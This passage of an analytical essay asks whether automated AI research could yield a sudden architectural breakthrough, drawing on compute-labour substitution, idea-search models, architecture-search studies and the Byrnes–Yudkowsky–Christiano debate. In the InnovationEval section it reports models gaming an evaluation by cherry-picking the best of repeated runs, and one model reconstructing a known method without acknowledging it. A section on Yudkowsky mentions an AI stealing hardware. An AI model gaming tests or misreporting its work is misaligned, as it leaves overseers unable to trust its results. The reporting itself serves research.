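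A ratio that changed over time would be a bigger problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes (for a given x). All the variation in experiments per researcher then comes from headcount, so the second specification can't show how companies adjust the number of experiments when the price of each one rises. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. It probably has, at least recently, since OpenAI's R&D spending and the size of its final training runs moved in opposite directions in 2025.

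The headcounts include all staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The model also treats all labour as the same, so neither estimate covers researchers who are smarter or faster.

Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either specification. The first, which uses raw compute, has better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ, and σ falls from 2.58 to about zero. This counts against raw compute, though less than it seems to, since adding a variable to a model that is already wrong can make the estimate worse. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham and others, and that paper calls the findings inconclusive, which seems right. The estimates show how much depends on the size of the necessary tests, but they are too fragile to establish a value for σ.

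### Better experiments instead of more

Even if near-frontier experiments are the right input, labour can increase their number by raising x. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, in effect assuming that AI systems won't be better than people at extrapolating from small tests. Suppose better experimental design makes a test at a thousandth of full size as informative as one at a hundredth used to be. The same chips can then run ten times as many useful tests, and every ceiling rises tenfold. For ρ = −0.2, the ceiling rises from 32 to 320.

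There is some reason to think that extra researchers will have difficulty making up for scarce compute in the search for architectures. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer only partly fits this pattern, because its lead over the LSTM grows with model size but its discoverers needed very little compute.

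The people who run these experiments also expect compute to matter. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. One of the main conclusions was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

The near-frontier objection is also much weaker if a company stops making its final runs larger, because each gain in efficiency then lets the company run more tests on models of the same ability. Anthropic's training runs in 2026 were fairly small, which suggests that something like this may already be happening.

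### Which measurement would settle it

The two specifications differ on whether a useful test has to grow in proportion to the final run. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. both say that this is unknown. Chan et al. add that if tests do have to grow this way, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible.

Their ideal study would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap, but it would have the same problem as the factory data. A manager would have to distinguish a 1.41-fold gain from a 1.38-fold one to tell a ρ of 0 from a ρ of −0.4.

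Cutting compute is a cheaper way to create a large difference in compute per researcher than hiring many more researchers. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. In the formula with equal weights, a team with a hundredth of the usual compute would produce 10% of the usual research effort if ρ is 0, but only 6% if ρ is −0.2 and 4% if ρ is −0.4.

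The trial would also have to include teams improving models of different sizes. If every model were the same size, T would be constant and counting near-frontier experiments would be the same as counting compute, so even a perfect trial couldn't distinguish between the specifications.

A more direct approach is to take a set of past innovations and find the smallest test that would have correctly predicted each one's benefit in a full-sized model. Raw compute is the right input if the smallest reliable test stays the same size as final runs grow tenfold, while near-frontier experiments are the right input if the test has to grow tenfold too. The answer could easily lie in between. It could also differ between kinds of innovation, so architectures need their own measurement. An average that included data filters and faster code could make the tests needed for a successor to the transformer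 look smaller than they are.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest scaling experiments to test how well algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Outside researchers can run these experiments at modest sizes, but checking the result at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run. Large laboratories are better placed because they could review their own records of which ideas worked best at each size and whether the advantage lasted.

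## Does more searching find new architectures or refine the old one?

A laboratory with plenty of researchers and chips still needs ideas worth testing. Automated researchers could write thousands of proposals for every one people write now, but the laboratory will build its next model on only a few of them. The benefit of having a hundred times as many ideas therefore depends on how much better the best one is.

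### Ideas as draws from a distribution

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, treats each new idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. In the model, technology advances only when a draw beats the best one so far, so breakthroughs become rarer as technology improves. Kortum wanted to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of researchers rose sixfold.

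*Innovation as a search process*, a textbook-style version of the model, gives the quality of ideas a Pareto distribution:

probability that quality exceeds x = (x_min / x)^k

Here x_min is the lowest possible quality, and the exponent k determines how thick the tail is, meaning how common exceptional ideas are. If k is 2, ideas that are twice as good are a quarter as common. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a much thinner tail. The table gives the expected quality of the best idea.

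| Number of ideas | Normal (standard deviations above average) | Pareto, k = 4 (multiples of x_min) | Pareto, k = 2 (multiples of x_min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 12 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 39 | 1,772 |

Going from 100 ideas to 10,000 makes the best one ten times as good if k is 2. With the bell curve, the best idea improves by only 1.3 standard deviations. If each standard deviation made training 1.2 times as efficient, the best of 100 ideas would make it about 1.6 times as efficient, and the best of 10,000 about twice as efficient. There may also be a hard limit on how good a network design can be, and once researchers are close to it, trying more ideas would gain them almost nothing.

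In the Pareto version, the best of N ideas improves in proportion to N^(1/k). This is the law of idea production with λ = 1 and β = k, so the returns to research, r, equal 1/k. The rough estimate of r ≈ 1 for AI would then mean k ≈ 1, a thicker tail than either Pareto column has. But that estimate covers all algorithmic progress, most of which comes from many small gains that add up. It is weak evidence about the tail for architectures, where one design has to beat another.

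The model also assumes that researchers can recognise the best idea. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and a small test gives each idea a score that correlates with its true quality at 0.5. The top-scoring idea out of 10,000 will on average be only 1.9 standard deviations better than the typical idea. A laboratory with just 100 ideas but a perfect test would average 2.5. Testing 10,000 ideas gives a better result than this only if the correlation is above about 0.65.

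### The transformer's survival since 2017

Nobody has a good count of the people looking for new architectures. Forethought roughly estimates 1,000- to 10,000-fold growth in frontier research labour over thirteen years, which at a steady pace means 120- to 590-fold between 2017 and 2026. Adjusted for overlap and weaker recruits, the estimate is tenfold a decade, or about eightfold over the same period.

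These figures can be used to check the search model. If ideas are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the best of N ideas is among the first n is n/N, whatever the shape of the distribution. The best design of 2017 would therefore have less than a 1% chance of still being the best in 2026 if the total number of ideas grew 120-fold over that period, and about a 13% chance if it grew eightfold.

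So either the transformer has been lucky, or researchers since 2017 have been trying new designs far less often than their numbers suggest. There is good evidence that most of them were improving the transformer instead. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares GPT-2 from 2019 with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and notes how similar their structures still are. Designers have changed how the network encodes word order, let groups of attention calculations share some of their data, and replaced one simple mathematical function with a more efficient one. Raschka calls these "minor refinements", but a new architecture now has to beat a transformer with years of them built in, on chips and software that engineers have tuned for the transformer.

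The transformer's survival is compatible with three explanations. Researchers may have mostly been refining it, and a large automated workforce told to look elsewhere might then find a successor fairly quickly. Somebody may already have published a better design that nobody has tested at scale, in which case the missing input is compute for large tests. Or there may be no much better design to find, however much anyone searches.

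### The challengers

Most proposed alternatives to the transformer address the same weakness, which is how quickly attention's computation grows with the length of a text. For each token, ordinary attention compares a vector called the query with a vector called the key from every earlier token, then blends those tokens' value vectors according to how well each key matches the query. Doubling the length of a text therefore quadruples the number of comparisons.

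Linear attention replaces this growing list of keys and values with one matrix of fixed size, S, which serves as the memory:

S_new = S_old + value × keyᵀ

output = S_new × query

Each token now costs the same however long the text is. But a matrix of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of associations without blurring them. DeltaNet, a linear-attention design from 2021, reduces the blurring by first looking up what the memory already returns for a key and then writing only the correction:

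S_new = S_old + b × (value − S_old × key) × keyᵀ

The number b sets how strongly to write. These designs carry a running state from token to token, as an LSTM does, but they change it only by linear operations, so chips can process many tokens at once during training.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the main alternatives with this kind of compute requirement into linear attention, state-space models such as Mamba, and linear recurrent networks such as RWKV. Hybrids such as Jamba alternate layers from different families. Recurrent-depth designs, such as Geiping and colleagues', address the separate problem of how many steps a network can take per token.

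None of these has replaced the transformer outright. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major frontier model of 2025 and 2026 that is open-weight (anyone can download its parameters) is a mixture-of-experts transformer. Raschka's May 2026 article on the changes from Google's Gemma 4 to DeepSeek V4 is about how new models reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts. Companies seldom publish the architectures of their strongest closed models, so outsiders can't rule out a bigger change there.

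But hybrids have begun to replace parts of the transformer. Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model that the Korean company Upstage released in 2026, uses three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of DeltaNet, for every layer of standard attention. Three-quarters of its attention layers therefore no longer use the transformer's original operation, although the rest of the structure is familiar. Whether that counts as a new architecture is partly a matter of definition, but it suggests that the transformer could be replaced gradually, without a sudden advance that forecasters could identify.

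### Automated searches

In early neural architecture search, from 2016 onwards, people defined a set of components, and a program chose combinations of them, trained these and kept those that performed well. Such a program can find the best combination of those components but can't add new ones.

Xu and colleagues built ASI-ARCH, a system whose designs are not limited to a fixed list of options. It uses language models to propose a design, write the code, train the network and analyse the result without human involvement. For each new attempt, it modifies one of its ten best designs so far, and it can consult a library of about 150 entries distilled from 100 papers on linear attention. They first released the work in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a title that refers to the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

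The search ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues selected about 150 for tests at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat the baseline. They trained the best five at 1.3 billion parameters. The top design scored 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet on average across 14 benchmarks, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, scored 0.34 points above it. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

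Xu and colleagues also report that the number of discoveries grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and conclude that more compute reliably produces more breakthroughs. The count does not support such a strong conclusion. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), a follow-up that reports the same 105 discoveries, makes clear that a "discovery" here is a design that beats a fixed baseline. If each attempt has a 6% chance of beating the baseline, the total rises linearly no matter how good the designs are, even if the search learns nothing. For a successor to the transformer, the useful measurement is how much the *best* design improves with ten times as many experiments.

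There are other reasons to be careful with the results:

- The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that guided the search, but by only 0.29 on six new ones.
- Gated DeltaNet, a human improvement on DeltaNet that later designs build on, scored 0.58 points *below* DeltaNet in the same comparison. Differences of half a point may therefore mean little at this scale.
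- The finalists trained on the same amount of text as DeltaNet but processed it more slowly, so they needed 21% to 48% more training time on the same hardware. Better code might close some of that gap.
- The main comparison contains no ordinary transformer.

The tests were also tiny. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each of the largest runs used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A final run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit Kaplan gave for most of the Claude models of 2026, is more than 800,000 times as large. The gains held up through a 65-fold increase in network size, which is some reassurance. The original transformer paper relied on even smaller experiments, so ASI-ARCH's tests were big enough to reveal a promising design, though not to justify adopting one.

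ASI-ARCH was also unlikely to recognise a very large advance. It automatically discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below the baseline, on the assumption that the network had access to the words it was supposed to predict. This precaution is sensible because most results that good come from bugs. But a later rerun with another language model reached 6.4% below the baseline within 120 attempts, so the cut-off was not far away. The rule discards the largest improvements, and a successor to the transformer would be among them.

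The winning designs mostly recombined existing components. Xu and colleagues had a language model label where each component came from. Among the 105 winners, 49% of components came from the human literature, 45% came from the system's own earlier experiments, and 6.6% were original. In the other designs, 10.4% of components were original. The winners relied heavily on gates (which control how much information passes) and convolutions (which blend neighbouring tokens), and rarely used unusual components. This looks much more like refinement than the step from LSTMs to transformers.

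The newer *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the variety of ideas matters as well as their number. The project gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering, dynamical systems and streaming algorithms. In each round, one copy proposed a change, two reviewers criticised it, and another agent built and trained the network. A copy earned a reward only for beating the best design so far. The next turn went to the copy with the best recent record, after adding a bonus for copies that had seldom been tried.

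After 80 rounds at 150 million parameters, Liu and colleagues scaled the best design up to 1.3 billion. It beat Gated DeltaNet-2, a more recent baseline than ASI-ARCH's, in every test category. Each network received the same number of training operations, so slower designs trained on less text. When all the copies had the same background, the search stopped improving early.

This fits Trammell's worry that copies of one model share blind spots. In the bell-curve model, the best of 10,000 independent ideas is 3.9 standard deviations above average. If the ideas correlate with one another at 0.75, the best is only 1.9 above, which is worse than the best of 100 independent ideas. A million identical researchers might therefore add surprisingly few independent ideas.

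The team could change only how the network stores and reads its memory. The number of layers, their width and the rest of each layer stayed fixed. Liu and colleagues therefore show that automated researchers can improve one family of architectures with few experiments, but their search could not have found a design outside that family.

### Rediscovering a human technique

In InnovationEval, the harder test that Owen used, AI systems try to invent a technique as good as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. The paper's technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO is a method for the later stages of training, so the test provides only indirect evidence about architecture.

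Owen gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Fable 5 produced no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from existing methods.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The practice works because, in the search model, the best of ten identical runs scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the typical run by luck alone. A laboratory that relied on automated researchers would have to check for this, which would use up some of the labour it had saved.

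The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but none of them fully matched its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it didn't acknowledge doing so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Access to the right idea wasn't enough, so a shortage of ideas can't fully explain the poor results.

This evidence covers one technique and a handful of models, and Owen stresses that progress has been exceptionally fast. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the architecture searches. ASI-ARCH and Liu's team started with a good design and a score a computer could calculate, and had many chances to improve the design. InnovationEval also provided a score, but SDPO's advantage came from a new mechanism that the agents didn't find by making adjustments.

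Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, comparing an AI agent to a robot that picks every apple within its reach. An agent can often greatly improve an algorithm that only humans have worked on, but a second agent of the same kind then finds little left to improve. They loosely estimate that, before getting stuck, agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem about as far as a month of professional work would. Each new generation of models can make improvements that the previous one could not, which brings another one-time gain.

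In this account, running more copies of a model uses up the improvements it can find sooner, but doesn't let it find others. If so, a forecast of a new architecture depends more on how capable the models are than on how many of them a company can run. Public data don't contradict this so far. METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found in August that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply, while that of optimisations showed no dramatic acceleration. However, laboratories may keep their best optimisations secret.

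### Choosing what to test

Research taste could compensate for a thin tail, because a researcher who spots good ideas early wastes fewer experiments on bad ones. Taste is hard to measure separately from coding skill. In *TasteVal*, the AI system being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. At least two experts worked on each of eight tasks, and each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip.

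The best model, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempt on each task to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In Forethought's formula, making experiments 2.3 times as productive would make discovery about 1.5 times as fast. The compute multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

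The tasks had clear scores and quick feedback. When *TasteVal* hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of one leading model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the best human experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The experts first measured how much the results of identical runs varied, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

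*TasteVal* also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a structural component that was absent from the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip seems to favor recombination for both people and models.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human research communities in four areas, including machine-learning systems and automated research. The AI proposals often identified the right general direction but fell short on the concrete approach. Agreement with a community is an awkward standard for originality, because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, they gave the lowest marks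 to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. On average, then, the unusual ideas were weak rather than overlooked. A search for the transformer's successor needs only one exceptional idea, though, and averages can't show whether one in 100,000 is exceptional.

Two studies of AI safety research separate judging ideas from testing them. One of them, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asked models to choose the better of two research proposals in 92 pairs, with experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. The best model agreed with the key 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Most models were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. The humans also found the task hard, agreeing with one another only about 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals.

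The gap between 60% and 77% could matter a great deal when choosing among many ideas. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, the answer key is correct and the pairs are random. The opinions of a judge who is right 60% of the time would then correlate with quality at about 0.31, compared with 0.75 for one who is right 77% of the time. The weaker judge's favourite out of 10,000 proposals would be about as good as the stronger judge's favourite out of ten. The real pairs were not random, since Baig and colleagues kept those with a clear difference in scores. The model's 60% is also uncertain by about ten points either way. But the calculation shows how easily poor judgement can offset a huge increase in the number of ideas.

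*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports a very different outcome from the same month, August 2026. Their AI researchers proposed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery, tested each method on public benchmarks, and succeeded on all ten. On deception, according to Anthropic, the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search.

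The AI researchers in that study could try many mediocre ideas because they had a benchmark to identify the ones that worked. The models in *TASTE* had to judge a proposal by reading it. A search for architectures involves both situations. A 20-million-parameter network can be scored quickly, so automated researchers can try thousands of designs at that size. But if a laboratory can afford only ten large tests and 105 designs look good when small, somebody still has to choose which ten to test.

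## Could a sudden advance come from small inputs?

The original transformer paper had eight authors, and its experiments would cost about $200 today. If the transformer's successor is just as cheap to find, a breakthrough could happen without more researchers or chips. Sudden progress would then not require larger inputs, even if automated research did supply them.

### A new kind of AI from a small group

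In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning the ability to work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes expects a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the brain's, to reach it with very little computing and research. This would be a bigger change than a new architecture, because it would replace the way the network learns as well as its design.

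The main evidence that a sudden advance could come from small inputs is the human brain. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and Byrnes believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, so it can't be too complicated. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which helped their ancestors on the savannah. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, there is a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out.

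Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, though researchers would probably use about ten H100 chips. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about two years and 0 to 30 person-years of work. By Byrnes's reading, AI systems in *AI 2027* do millions of person-years of work to make the same transition.

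Most forecasts of sudden progress involve an increase in R, the research effort in the law of idea production. Byrnes in effect expects a jump in θ, the constant that determines how much a given effort achieves. Multiplying θ by 1,000 raises the growth rate 1,000-fold. If λ, the exponent on R, is 0.5, R would have to be a million times larger to have the same effect.

But the 30 person-years cover only the final stage. Byrnes thinks most of the work comes earlier, in getting the new algorithm to do anything that language models can't, and points out that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. Researchers who got stuck near the end could also look up details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. The discovery would therefore take a lot of research in total, but it would seem to take little because other people had already done most of it and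 hardly anyone would notice the project until it was nearly finished.

Byrnes expects the new paradigm to arrive between 2030 and 2050. He describes how a breakthrough could be sudden without a surge in inputs, but gives no particular reason to expect one in 2027.

### Improvements that lead to more improvements

A small advance could also have a large effect by making the next one easier. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) calls the crucial quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI can improve itself with the ability it has just gained.

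Suppose each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of the same size. As long as k is below 1, one improvement then leads to a total of:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A project could spend years raising k to 0.99 with modest results, and then remove the limit with one more small increase.

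Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod another twelve inches out of a pile of uranium and graphite. That raised k, the average number of neutrons each neutron went on to produce, to 1.0006, and the reaction began to double every two minutes. This tiny last step worked only because the team had already stacked 57 layers of bricks.

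The pile is only an illustration. Yudkowsky's evidence that k could exceed 1 in AI comes largely from evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and works slowly. A gene with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. If such a crude process could produce human intelligence, engineers shouldn't find it harder to do so. Evolution also took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*, so the last stage doesn't seem to have been especially hard. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI could probably start a chain of self-improvement well before it matched a brilliant scientist.

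This is decent evidence that the search doesn't have to be sophisticated, but much weaker evidence about how long it has to be. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that evolution went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before producing humans. Engineers can skip most of that trial and error because they can plan ahead, but nobody knows how much would be left.

The inputs don't stay small in Yudkowsky's scenario either, because he imagines the AI buying or stealing far more hardware soon after it begins to improve itself. Byrnes's scenario is a clearer example of an advance from small inputs, since it doesn't require the AI to improve itself.

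### Would somebody have found it already?

The usual objection, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that if an idea is very valuable and takes few resources to develop, somebody would probably have found a weaker version of it earlier. The weaker version would have attracted money and researchers, who would have improved it step by step, so the full version would be only slightly better than the one before it.

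In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how useful the weaker versions that precede a breakthrough would be. Yudkowsky accepted that they exist but denied that they have proportionate effects. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical and produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't just versions of it that flew 80% slower. An AI project with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs might have 95% of the technology and still get no results.

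Yudkowsky also points to chimpanzees, which share most of our brain design but have come nowhere near getting a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so usefulness should rise more steadily. That is a fair reason to distrust the comparison, but as Yudkowsky replies, it doesn't establish that AI progress will be smooth.

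Some of these examples show that progress can be sudden, but not that it can come from small inputs. According to Yudkowsky, AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go with little new technology, but it came from DeepMind, a Google company with plenty of money and chips. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, a company invests $100 million in scaling up an AI after an exciting result.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive suddenly after years in which they were already possible, but lists some exceptions. They vary in how much they prove:

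- **Wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025.** People overlooked both ideas for a long time, but few engineers were looking for them.
- **Bitcoin.** This is a better example, because no earlier system had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. However, bitcoins were worth almost nothing for the first year, and their value grew as many other people invested money and computing power.
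- **Nuclear chain reactions.** Byrnes includes these only tentatively, since they had to wait for advances in nuclear physics. Fermi's pile ran four years after the discovery of fission.

Byrnes also argues that a simple idea can take a long time to find. Many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and confusion about causal inference lasted for decades before Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. So a new paradigm could be simple even though nobody has found it yet, but a long search for it would still take a lot of research.

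Christiano's objection is strongest where many people are searching. AI companies spend enormous sums, but most of their researchers have been refining the transformer. So they are unlikely to have all missed a large improvement to the transformer that takes little research to find. It is more plausible that they have missed a different design.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt applies the objection to brain-like AI. The first working version will probably be inefficient and need a huge cluster of chips. Greenblatt expects such a system to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core also doesn't make development quick. Greenblatt thinks someone could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, but reaching today's models took many years of research.

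Byrnes replies that an incomplete version would be worse than existing language models, so nobody would pay for it and few people would notice it. Much depends on whether developers could combine an incomplete version with a language model and get something better than either. Greenblatt expects they could, partly by training the new system to imitate human text. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder the way the new system learns.

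Another commenter argues that evolution built the brain through small changes that each had to be useful, so partial copies should be useful too. Someone else replies that engineers copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until they added the last piece, even though inventors had developed it gradually. Both points seem right, and which applies depends on the order researchers work out the parts in.

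Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Greenblatt also gives about a 10% chance that a sudden jump of any origin, equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, occurs before AI can fully automate AI research. Both are personal guesses, but they illustrate that someone can take sudden jumps fairly seriously while doubting that they will come from small inputs.

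### The scale at which the transformer won

The transformer is the best test case because its history is well known. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) collects the computing figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The smaller of the paper's two main models took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train and did at least as well as an earlier translation system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, more than 20 times as many. The larger took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and performed about as well as a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹, about 50 times as many. The second comparison overstates the transformer's advantage because the other system was an ensemble, which combines the answers of several networks and so requires extra computation.

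Even so, the transformer's advantage was already clear at a scale that is tiny by today's standards. A final training run of 10²⁶ operations uses more than four million times as much compute as training the larger 2017 model did.

"Attention Is All You Need" had only eight authors, but it built on earlier research. Translation systems already used attention alongside recurrence, and other researchers had introduced layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, the year before. The decisive step was to remove the recurrence and rely on attention. Counting only this paper's inputs leaves out the earlier work it used.

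A design that outperforms others at translation could still have lost its advantage in larger networks. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, to measure how the advantage changes with scale. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

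The first experiments removed individual improvements from a small modern transformer, and most turned out to give a gain of less than 2x. In the smallest tests, all the changes since the LSTM, including the transformer itself, gave a combined gain of 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x expected from multiplying their separate gains. Small improvements therefore fell far short of explaining the 22,000x gain.

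The missing gains appeared when they compared the two architectures at increasing scale:

| Point of comparison | Transformer's advantage over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Small experiments, easy target | 7.9x |
| Small experiments, harder target | 29x |
| Typical compute of 2017 | about 77x |
| 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of 2023 | 352x |

The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. For the two designs to reach the same loss, the new design's compute multiplier must be proportional to:

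C^(1 − p/q)

If p is 0.06 and q is 0.09 (invented values), the exponent is one-third, so the new design's advantage grows tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute.

Searches that rely on small tests could therefore miss valuable designs. With the same values, a design that would be 5x as compute-efficient as the old one in a final run would be only 0.5x as efficient in a test a thousandth of the size. Researchers would see that it needed twice as much compute and would probably drop it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some designs perform worse at small scale and better at large scale. A small group could invent such a design and have no way of knowing it was valuable.

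Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of that came from the switch to transformers and 16% from Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Progress in architecture therefore looks more like one huge step and many small ones than steady improvement, which supports forecasters who take sudden advances seriously. But much of the value of the switch to transformers came after 2017, because companies kept training larger ones.

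The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the figure of 352, because the large-scale figures are extrapolated from very small networks and a modest error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change them a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning to train transformers well and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

### Which improvements need large-scale tests

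The report by Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. They put the transformer and mixture of experts in the compute-dependent group.

They also trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured how five changes affected the compute needed. The changes included multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing data between attention calculations; sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones; rotary encoding, which represents word order; and FlashAttention, which computes attention faster on the same chip.

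| Change | Group | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

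In Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson, one of the team, contrasted the 3.5x with the 10x to 50x that compute-dependent advances can deliver. Josephson guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. If the gains multiply, the estimates the team took from earlier papers imply a share of 86% to 89% on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share, 88%, though the two studies cover different improvements.

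The experiments are weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The combined gain from "independent" changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with calling them independent. Neither of the "dependent" changes had a multiplier above 1 at either size, so the team had to infer their value in large models from other people's work. The paper also lists a multiplier of 0.96 for sparse attention at the larger size, which looks inconsistent with its own definition. Sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the unmodified network (3.42 against 3.54), so its multiplier should be at least 1.

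Researchers could already measure a large gain from the transformer in small experiments, so Josephson goes too far in concluding that the largest advances take a lot of compute to find as well as to validate. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often first identify a compute-dependent idea in a small experiment.

Davidson objects that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world can run fewer near-frontier tests than before. Josephson answers that small experiments have grown too. A test on hundreds of H100s may be small to a leading laboratory, but it would have been very large a few years ago. It can be large enough to reveal an advantage that grows with scale.

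### Cheap hardware as an earlier investment

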